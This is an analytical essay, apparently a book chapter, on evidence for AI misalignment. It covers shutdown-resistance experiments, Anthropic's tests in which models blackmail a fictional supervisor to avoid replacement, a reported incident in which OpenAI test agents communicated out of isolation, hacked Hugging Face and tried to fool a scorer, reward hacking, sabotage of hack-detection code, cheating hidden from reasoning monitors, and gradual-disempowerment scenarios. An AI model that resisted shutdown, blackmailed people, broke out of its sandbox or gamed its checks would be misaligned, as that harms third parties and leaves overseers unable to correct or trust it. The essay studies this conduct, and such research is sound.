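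Ambiguous instructions explain much of what Palisade found, but Grok 4's 67 per cent is hard to explain this way, because the instruction said what to do if the task and the shutdown conflicted. Even confusion can be dangerous, since real instructions are often unclear and nobody can check the wording of each one a hundred times. Thorstad points out, however, that the lasting problem lay mainly with one model out of thirteen, in one kind of task, where continuing harmed nobody. Companies have also released several generations of models since o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, so these rates may not hold for current systems.

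### Blackmail in a fictional office

Anthropic's tests found a more serious kind of resistance. A model working for a fictional company could learn from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic repeated the test on models from several developers for its 2025 report "Agentic Misalignment". In the main comparison, the models faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the company's new plans. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Either one alone led some models to misbehave.

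Critics called the scenario contrived, and it was. The inbox contained a threat, a secret and a deadline, and very little that pointed to a gentler solution. Anthropic acknowledged that it had pushed the models towards a choice between failure and harm, and said that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. But a crash test is also contrived, and it still shows what happens to a car that hits a wall. Similarly, the 96 per cent figure is evidence that the models' training had not ruled out blackmail under pressure, though it does not estimate how often blackmail would occur in real use.

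A model may also realise that it is in a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting, it blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test. It may have behaved better when it said it was in a test because it thought somebody was watching, or because it cared less about the outcome of a situation it took to be fictional. Either way, good behaviour in a test that a model can recognise is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

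### Survival, zeal or imitation?

The same act of resistance to shutdown could have at least three causes. A model might have a lasting goal and try to keep running so it can pursue it, as Omohundro predicted. It might be strongly focused on finishing its current task and treat a shutdown like any other obstacle, such as a missing file. Or it might be imitating the text it learned from, which includes novels about machines that resist being shut down and essays by researchers who expect them to. When a model is placed in a similar scene, it may continue it in the familiar way.

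Zeal for a task is close to Omohundro's argument, since a model that wants to solve ten problems does need to stay on until the tenth. The two differ in what happens next. A model that is merely zealous has no reason to resist once it has finished, or if another system will finish for it, while a model with a lasting goal still has one. An experiment could separate the causes by changing one feature of the situation at a time:

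| | Lasting goal | Zeal for the task | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after the task is finished | Resists | Complies | Resists if the scene resembles a familiar story |
| Task cancelled, but the model stays on | Complies | Resists | Mostly complies |
| Shutdown during the task, in dull technical language | Resists | Resists | Mostly complies |

Each column has a different pattern, so running all three conditions would be more informative than repeating one of them any number of times. The instructions would have to be equally clear in all three, or ambiguity would spoil the comparison. To test imitation more directly, researchers could train two small models on the same text, but leave stories and essays about machines resisting shutdown out of one model's training data, and then compare the models.

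The existing evidence fills in only part of the table. For the maths problems, zeal combined with unclear instructions is the best explanation, because resistance mostly vanished when the models were told that finishing was not the priority. The models also complied when Rajamanoharan and Nanda talked of wiping them out, which is some evidence against imitation, since such talk sounds like the start of a science fiction story. Palisade, however, has reported that some models resisted more often when told that they would never run again, which fits either a lasting goal or imitation. In Anthropic's office scenario, zeal cannot easily explain why models turned to blackmail when they faced replacement but had no conflict with the company's aims. Imitation is a serious possibility because the scenario closely resembles a television drama.

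A threat to a supervisor would still be harmful if the model were only imitating what it had read, but the remedy would be different. Developers could change what the model reads, or train it on examples of machines that accept correction. If the threat came from a lasting goal, they would have to find that goal and alter it.

### Getting an agent to stop when asked

The theorems mostly describe an agent that receives no requests from people. An agent might prefer to stay on in general and still prefer to stop when asked. Thorstad compares this to walking his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found than leave it, but would rather drop it than disobey him. A request to stop also carries information, because people seldom make one without a reason. An agent that cares about the results, and is unsure whether it has judged them correctly, should take the request as a sign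 that something is wrong. The off-switch game, a model of a machine that is uncertain about its own goal, makes this idea precise.

Other researchers would rather not depend on how an agent interprets a request. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to have no preference between a long run and a short one, while still collecting as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button that extends it to five and brings more coins within reach. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button. One trained by Cullen and colleagues has no incentive to prolong its run. It presses the button about half the time and collects fewer coins as a result.

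Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax", and it grows with the number of coins that an agent can reach only in a longer run. A company that accepted the loss while its rivals did not would be at a disadvantage, like the farmer who is the only one to run a filter. How much loss is worth accepting depends on how often agents would resist when the stakes were high, and we cannot yet tell that from tests with maths problems and imaginary supervisors.

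## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face: goals produced by training

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, though no person had told them to. OpenAI had given them computer security puzzles and meant to keep each one isolated from the others and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack, and the attackers got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private code.

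Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's own reports and from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They took no payment, but they used OpenAI's models for free and let the company remove confidential details. Their remit covered what the agents did and wrote, but not how training had shaped the agents, so the only evidence on that question comes from OpenAI.

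### A test with impossible questions

The puzzles came from a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent that got the flag any other way would fail. But some of the weaknesses cannot be used to reach the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

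About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that rarely gave up, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that let them work out the correct flag for any task without solving it, according to Redwood researcher Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation.

The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. But some of them had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get past this check, and they broke into Hugging Face hoping to find something useful there. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so none of this improved their scores.

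### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise calls looking up solutions "a primary driver". METR concluded instead that most of the attackers were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. It used an AI system to read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every reason each one gave.

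| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software in their own task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. METR's account is more convincing, because agents that already had a way to produce any flag had little need to steal one. But the two accounts overlap, since an agent that wants to read someone else's successful attempt may be looking for the answer or for a clue to what the scorer accepts, and both are ways to pass a test without doing it. OpenAI itself says that many agents kept going after they had the flag because of what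 they believed about the scorer.

The counts are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting, which meant judging the motives of attackers that included copies of itself, and METR had no time to check the results in detail. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task but took part anyway. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours took part. A few withdrew and called the activity unethical. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. In about 1,300 records, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

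It is harder to tell what the agents wanted for its own sake, because their written reasoning in the records is mostly about means. An agent that writes "we need to understand the scorer" might ultimately want a high score, be unable to leave any task unfinished, or have taken on the group's aims. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs and help only the others. This is weaker evidence against a purely selfish interest in the score than it seems, because the volunteers whose reasoning METR describes mostly thought they had already spoiled their own chances. One still had a very large budget for further work but decided that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one of these experiments cancelled its own part minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

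A new experiment could separate these motives better than more reading of the old records. Researchers could tell some agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted the score should then submit and stop. Researchers could guarantee other agents a pass at the start. If those agents still worked on the group's projects, the score could not be the reason. Another weakness of the records is that about 7 per cent of them contain entries that agents faked. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

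### Why a reward is not yet a goal

OpenAI had trained these models partly by reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, this works by letting the model attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and then changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, by

learning rate × reward × the direction that makes the same attempt more likely.

The reward sets the size of the change to the model's weights, but the model doesn't have to see the reward, let alone want it. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, made this argument in "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" (2022). Training makes whatever thinking produced a rewarded attempt more likely, as with the child praised for neat handwriting.

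The same formula explains reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The best-known case comes from a boat-racing game that OpenAI used in 2016. The program got points for hitting targets along the course. It learnt to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, without finishing the race. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

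Impossible tasks make the problem much worse. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task and cheats in ten of them, always successfully. If half of its honest attempts succeed, training reinforces 495 honest attempts and ten cheats, so about 2 per cent of the attempts it reinforces are cheats. If a fault has made the task impossible to solve honestly, every honest attempt fails and training reinforces only the cheats. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but says it is difficult, at its scale, to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

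A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues described the classic demonstration, which used a simple platform game called CoinRun, in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022). The agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right during training. After the agent had trained on 100,000 levels, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped over pits and dodged monsters skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

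In training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had always earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one over the other. CoinRun doesn't show that the agent had represented the end of the level as a goal, because a habit of moving right while avoiding obstacles would produce the same run. One test would be to build levels that end on the left and see whether the agent learns to turn round. ExploitGym's impossible tasks did something similar to moving the coin. Solving the puzzle normally satisfies the scorer too, but these puzzles could not be solved, and most of the agents on the message board tried to satisfy the scorer anyway.

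Evan Hubinger and colleagues had set out a more general worry in "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches for plans or outputs that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, even though it is the product of a search for things that hold water in. Training is also a search, and sometimes the network it finds is itself an optimiser, with an objective that may differ from the one used in training.

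In 2019 this was mostly a hypothesis. The July agents compared plans against an aim they stated in words, which comes close to the definition. But part of that aim came from OpenAI, which had instructed them to get the flag. Training seems to have taught them to put passing ahead of the rule about how to pass.

### The comparison with natural selection

Hubinger and colleagues used humans as their example of a learned optimiser. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving descendants, and it produced people who want food, sex, friends and status. These were good proxies for most of human history, but people can now satisfy some of these desires without helping themselves survive or reproduce, for example by drinking diet cola or using contraception. Learning about evolution doesn't change what people want. A biologist who understands exactly what selection favoured has no more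 reason than anyone else to want as many children as possible. If the same is true of AI systems, a model could fully understand what its designers wanted and still pursue something else.

Quintin Pope disputed this comparison in "Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn" (2023), arguing that selection and training change different things. Selection changes genes, which build a brain that then learns from experience for decades, but it cannot change what an adult has come to want. Training directly changes the network that acts, after every batch of attempts. On this view, training is more like one person's learning over a lifetime. Developers can also notice that a model has learnt the wrong thing and retrain it within days, while selection has had only a few generations to respond to contraception.

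Because of these differences, we can't infer from human history how often training will go wrong. The comparison shows only that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. CoinRun is better evidence about AI because it used the same kind of training. Pope's point about speed also depends on someone noticing the problem. The same process that adjusted the agents' weights after each attempt also rewarded them for cheating.

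### Did training teach them to cheat?

After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of records from training and testing for signs of similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI reports that similar cheating became more common during the training runs behind the research model. It also reports that in one run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings beyond what their tasks allowed.

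OpenAI trains its models to divide up work using an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised a way to reach each other, and training reinforced this. Over the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Rewarding communication in general should have raised both rates, so the pattern better fits training having strengthened the specific exchanges that helped agents get answers. The research model had also trained during weeks when an earlier message board was in use, so July was not its first exposure to the idea.

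This makes it likely that training contributed to the attack, but doesn't show that training caused it. OpenAI knew what it was looking for when it designed the search, and it says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed". To find out, it would have to train a second copy of the model without the faulty tasks and give it the same test. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask after such incidents whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Nobody outside OpenAI has yet checked this for the July agents.

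Anthropic had already tested where rewarded cheating can lead. For "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where they knew those cheats would work. Once the model had learnt to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. In half of its answers to simple questions, such as what its goals were, its private reasoning included plans to look more cooperative than it was. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

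The researchers' most effective remedy was to add a line to the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns that it is the sort of system that breaks rules, and that permission to cheat prevents this.

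Anthropic chose tasks it knew were vulnerable and taught the cheats in advance, so its percentages do not predict how often this happens in normal training. OpenAI's later case is closer to normal training, since METR understood that nobody had built the research model to display bad behaviour. The July agents also look less generally hostile than Anthropic's model. They vetoed the email, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they meant to deceive people rather than automatic checks. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to break into other systems. That result fits a strong habit that depends on the setting better than a fixed goal that the agents pursued in all circumstances.

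### One agent, hundreds, or a crowd?

The agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", and they organised their work. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and nine of the thirty agents METR sampled had received work that could be traced to it. Projects had owners, and agents could veto a plan or ask others to hold off. In one team, the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because the team allowed only one agent to make changes. It looked up how long a different agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The file's owner later returned and thanked it.

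Small teams like this one came close to List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent, since they had shared information, a shared aim and a procedure for acting on both. The swarm as a whole fits less well because it had no procedure for settling what all its members believed or wanted. One agent gave the rest about forty seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead. Others complained that their requests to pause had been ignored. More importantly, List and Pettit's theory is designed for groups whose attitudes cannot be inferred from their members' attitudes one by one. The swarm's attitudes could be inferred from those of almost any member, because nearly all were copies of one model and many were stuck on the same kind of task.

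The similarity between the agents explains much of how they organised. Some of them set up a message board, and five hours later others, unaware of it, started what became the main one. Newcomers understood terse messages that would have baffled a human reader. Hall and Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium because they faced the same problem with the same knowledge, and these agents also had the same training. The swarm is therefore best described as many agents with the same trained habits, which made it easy for them to build an organisation.

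The organisation then began to influence what individual agents did. One agent stopped because it thought that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals among the causes of the incident. The organisation was also fairly durable. On 12 July a large share of the runs ended at once, including those of all eleven main coordinators that METR had identified, and the attack on Hugging Face faded. By the next day another agent was coordinating work, mostly against OpenAI's own systems.

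The difference matters for prevention. Wells Fargo dismissed thousands of employees, but the fraud continued because their replacements faced the same pressure. Shutting down individual agents would have failed for a similar reason, because any new copies OpenAI launched would have had the same habits. Cutting off communication would have limited what the agents achieved together, but each agent that got stuck would still have looked for a way to cheat. Retraining could change all the copies at once. OpenAI says it now rewards models for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely, and trains them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

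### The four questions

The relevant outcome is getting a passing score without solving the puzzle. The agents adapted their methods to this outcome far more flexibly than the pricing programs did to theirs, and hundreds of them switched projects within hours when the attack seemed promising. They also represented the outcome in sentences that investigators could read. Many of them gained access and collected login details with no definite use in mind, as expected from the argument about convergent instrumental goals, although some were willing to end their own runs.

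No person wanted this outcome. OpenAI ran the test to find out what its models could do, and passing by cheating would have made the result worthless.

People could correct the agents but were slow to do so. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests on 7 July, before the leaders of the response understood what the message board meant. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and made the connection the next day. By 25 July, it had stopped all use of the research model.

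OpenAI now has AI monitors read its agents' reasoning during training and testing, and estimates that they would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach. This monitoring depends on agents writing down what they are doing. The July agents were very open about cheating, perhaps because OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing what its models write in their reasoning. When its researchers trained a model in 2025 with a penalty for reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model learnt to stop mentioning it but continued to cheat.

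## An economy run by AI systems that no one directs

Hugging Face could cut off OpenAI's agents because it could see that somebody was attacking its systems. Some researchers worry that people could gradually lose control of the economy to AI systems that attack nobody and break no laws. Nothing close to this has happened, but the scenario builds on things that do happen, such as firms copying a rival's way of cutting costs to avoid losing business.

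### The production web

Critch (2021) gives the best-known version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Competing companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flows, messages and office relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do nearly all of their job. Firms that let the software decide can negotiate and deliver faster, and the others fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities start to trade mainly with one another. With robotic factories, they can eventually make almost anything without buying from outside the group. Critch calls this network the production web.

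At first people benefit, because goods are cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. Each firm aims, roughly, to maximise production in its industry, though its software is actually driven by a mass of numbers tuned in training for business success. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leave auditors little to examine. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Courts don't help, because they judge competition cases by whether consumers are worse off, and prices are low. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms for their basic needs and cannot stop them. The firms then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need.

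Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But some countries relax their rules to attract business and grow rich, so the stricter countries must follow or lose influence. Critch calls this pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that carries on when somebody interferes with part of it, and in which it matters little who performs each step.

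An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The person in front may drop back and let someone else lead. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier than persuading one member to leave. Similarly, shutting down one company might do little to stop the production web, while an agreement that reduced the competitive pressure on all the companies might stop it.

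The comparison is imperfect because the walkers all want to reach the restaurant, while nobody in the production web wants to run out of oxygen. The production web keeps going because any firm that slows down loses business to its competitors. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, says that the structure of the market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, explains such cases better than what particular firms do. Dafoe's account of competition between societies has the same form.

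Three invented stories with the same ending can't show that the ending would hold under different conditions, since their author chose it each time. Simulated economies would give better evidence if researchers varied the number of firms, the laws and the order of automation, and checked whether people lost control in most of the simulations.

### What is easy to measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) had described a similar decline with a different cause. Machine learning is good at goals that people can measure, because it can try many things and keep what scores well. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes but cannot directly count the crimes that happen. Software could lower the reported number by preventing burglaries or by making them tedious to report.

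Human institutions have this problem too, as Wells Fargo did with its sales ratio. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out that the argument needs an extra premise: the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals is much larger for machine learning than for people and institutions. If so, measurable goals will crowd out the rest as AI does more of the work. People can replace a bad measure once they notice it, but they will increasingly rely on the same systems to check whether the new one is working.

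In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the result to hiring 100 billion employees. The people who delegated the work would have no other way to get it done. If they wanted to reverse the decision, almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would be against them.

### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do in large part because they need people to do the work. People also steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. The role of this need for human labor is easy to overlook because every economy so far has had it.

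People have money to spend mainly because employers need their labour. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would disappear, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want to buy. Merely expecting AI to take over jobs could speed this up. A student who thinks software will soon do a job won't train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives firms another reason to buy the software.

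People might still grow richer for a time. Suppose their income doubles from 60 to 120 while the whole economy grows from 100 to 2,000. Their share falls from 60 per cent to 6. If the price of land rises in line with the economy, it goes up twentyfold, and people can afford a tenth as much land as before. A loss of relative influence can therefore make people poorer in absolute terms, at least in things whose supply is fixed.

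Ideas have so far needed people to spread them. This has limited how harmful a lasting belief can be, since a sect that persuades its members to starve themselves soon dies out. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an idea in circulation even if nobody believed it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The example shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another, but not that it can do so without people, because Sydney spread through people who found it fascinating.

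States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A ruler who treats them too badly loses revenue or the army's obedience. Governments that live on oil income depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police could be in the same position. But Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that institutions can survive such a change if they are strong enough when it begins.

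If the government taxes AI companies to replace lost wages with an income for everyone, citizens will depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If they ask the state to protect them from manipulative media, it gains power over what they read. The companies can use their growing wealth to lobby against both measures, and a country that restricts AI anyway may fall behind others that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that the economy, culture and the state will keep one another in check, as people usually expect.

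### Would the owners let it happen?

None of this changes who is legally in charge. Shareholders can still dismiss a chief executive, and voters can still dismiss a government. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes placing AI agents inside a new kind of company with human owners, considers the objection that this would hasten disempowerment and suggests a partly political remedy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains that elections work as a control because a government that acts against voters' wishes won't stay in power, so there are things it won't try.

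Such control works only if people know when to use it. Wells Fargo's board had the legal authority it needed, but for years it lacked the facts. Ownership may also protect wealth better than influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong position at the start. Many landowners still stayed rich for generations. If people end up like them, they may live comfortably but have little say in decisions.

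Christiano objected to the production web on different grounds. He argued that shareholders want to live and to have income they can spend, so a firm whose software did what they wanted would not keep producing until nobody could breathe. Its automated chief executive would tell them where the market was heading and help them reach an agreement with other firms. If it didn't, it was misaligned, and the story describes an ordinary alignment failure.

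Critch replied with an example in which an automated chief executive meets its board regularly so that the directors can correct it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to make more decisions by itself. The system warns that it will then serve the directors less well, but they tell it to go ahead because their rivals are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop. Christiano answered that alignment research tries to prevent exactly this problem, in which a system keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want.

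Much of this dispute is about how expensive it is to stay in control. Christiano thinks that it costs very little. Suppose investors on average reinvest 99 per cent of their income, and one of them reinvests only 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, then by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, that investor's share of it is

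10,000^(95/99) ÷ 10,000 = 0.69

of what it was. Christiano's own rough estimate was that it would fall by about half. In either case, the generous investor still owns a large piece of a vastly larger economy.

Christiano's argument accounts for the money spent on people but not the time spent waiting for them, which is what worries Critch's board. If a director needs a day to approve a deal that a rival's software can close in a second, the company may lose the deal even if it spends very little on people. His argument is therefore strong where owners can set general aims in advance and check the results later, but weaker where they need to judge each decision as it comes.

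Another reader of Critch's essay thought that governments would step in, because a few large states have regulated companies over dangers much smaller than human extinction and have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that an uncontrolled economy would kill them too. Critch still estimated, without using a model, at least a 10 per cent chance that competition between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single system would take over the world.

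An honest warning also helps less when the user gains and someone else loses. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, so the rest of the team can't meet. But in its experiments, more capable assistants did not always harm bystanders more, and the harm depended heavily on the assistants' objective.

### Could trade protect people?

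A firm has to sell to somebody, and today's customers are mostly people. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most of them could still have well-paid work even if AI were better at everything. The amount of AI is limited, so its owners would use it where it was most valuable and pay people to do the rest, much as a surgeon who types quickly still hires a secretary. But Smith admits that if energy can be turned into more computing power, it could be profitable to starve people and use the energy to make more AI.

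Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when trade would protect people from AI that cared nothing about them. The two sides divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need only a quarter of the stock to be as well off as before. Suppose also that a quarter is enough to keep them working. If the AI leaves them that quarter, it has three quarters of the stock and their help in using it. If it takes everything, it loses their help and produces only a fraction θ of what the whole stock could yield. It gains from the deal only if

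θ < 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

If the AI can produce more than 75 per cent of full output without people, trade alone no longer protects them. Their protection depends on how well the AI does without human help, not on how much it produces in total. Once it needs no help at all, people can keep their quarter only if they can destroy more than a quarter of what it produces. A government that can switch off data centres might have that power.

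Mohseni's model is a useful way to state the disagreement, but it doesn't settle it. Mohseni assumes that AI will come to need people less, and that the damage people can do will shrink relative to what AI produces. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people could live on the income from what they own, under a law that all parties accept. In Mohseni's model, that would work only as long as the AI would lose more by breaking the law than by keeping it. Barnett, of Mechanize, replies that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. That may be true of deliberate harm, but the firms in Critch's story use up the oxygen unintentionally.

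### Would people sit still?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out most of what sociologists know about technological change. In these accounts, feedback loops only make things worse and people mostly watch. But in the past, people have organised and fought. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. The workers most at risk now are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the English textile workers were. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread at the same speed everywhere, since Europe, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

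This is a good objection to any claim that the decline would be smooth or certain, but it shows less about where things would end. The loom-breakers lost, and differences in national laws help only if the stricter countries can keep up with the others. Kulveit and colleagues consider protest, but they expect that a state with advanced surveillance could stop it before it grew. Both sides could therefore accept that resistance is worth much more early than late.

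The other side has produced a simulation, but it isn't strong evidence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models governments that attend to visible crises, neglect slow problems and gradually lose the experts who could overrule AI systems. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if they have ways to contest decisions and protect attention for important problems. These figures depend on Sahoo's assumptions about how fast expertise decays and how hard it is to rebuild. Nobody has measured either under these conditions, because no government relies on AI of this kind.

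### What anyone can measure now

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking people's influence directly, and labour's share of income is the easiest measure to start with. They put it at around 60 per cent of American GDP for more than a century. US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, which cover only businesses outside farming, show a fall from over 60 per cent in 2000 to around 55 per cent in the mid-2020s. Much of that fall came before 2015, when few firms could have replaced anyone with AI, so a lower share doesn't by itself show that AI is taking over. A steady share wouldn't rule it out either, because a company might keep paying its managers well to approve whatever the software recommends.

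Surveys of how many firms use AI have a similar weakness, because they measure how widely AI has spread but not how much authority it has. A company whose staff draft letters with a chatbot can give the same answer as one whose software chooses suppliers and sets prices.

A count of decisions made without human review would be more informative, but no general public count exists. Even for German petrol stations, economists had to infer which ones used pricing software. Review can also be a formality. An official who approves 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. It would be more informative to record how often reviewers reject a recommendation, whether their decision stands, and whether the office could work for a week without the software.

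More is known about individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' picture of reality, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Severe cases came up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though users tended to rate such conversations more highly. A popular chatbot has so many conversations that even this rate could mean many severe cases. The study also suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business while their human members lose sight of what they value, the number of people employed could stay the same while their influence fell.

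None of these figures could show that the loss was permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more automation counts as an existential catastrophe only if people have also lost any realistic means of regaining their influence. The week without software would be a useful test of this, because an office that failed it would have lost the ability to take its work back, even if people still signed every form.

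### A process without a director

In this outcome, the economy keeps growing while people have less and less say in it. Competition would adapt to restrictions, because if one country banned automated managers, firms could move to another. But it would adapt towards faster and cheaper production, so if people were the fastest and cheapest workers, it would keep them employed.

Firms and their software would represent sales, output and profit and choose their actions accordingly, but no plan would need to mention pushing people aside. The July agents, by contrast, wrote down their goals. Hardly anyone would want people pushed aside, although some people do want full automation, many would enjoy the cheap goods, and each board would want its own company to survive.

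Critch declines to call such a process an agent because doing so would cause more confusion than it's worth. This seems right, since nobody could negotiate with the process or find where its goal is stored. A single firm may well be an agent and can change its policy, but its rivals will then take its customers. To correct the process, people would have to use taxes, laws or agreements between countries to change what all the firms gain by automating. They would need to do this while officials could still check a company's accounts without relying on its software.

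## Machines built to serve a goal they do not know

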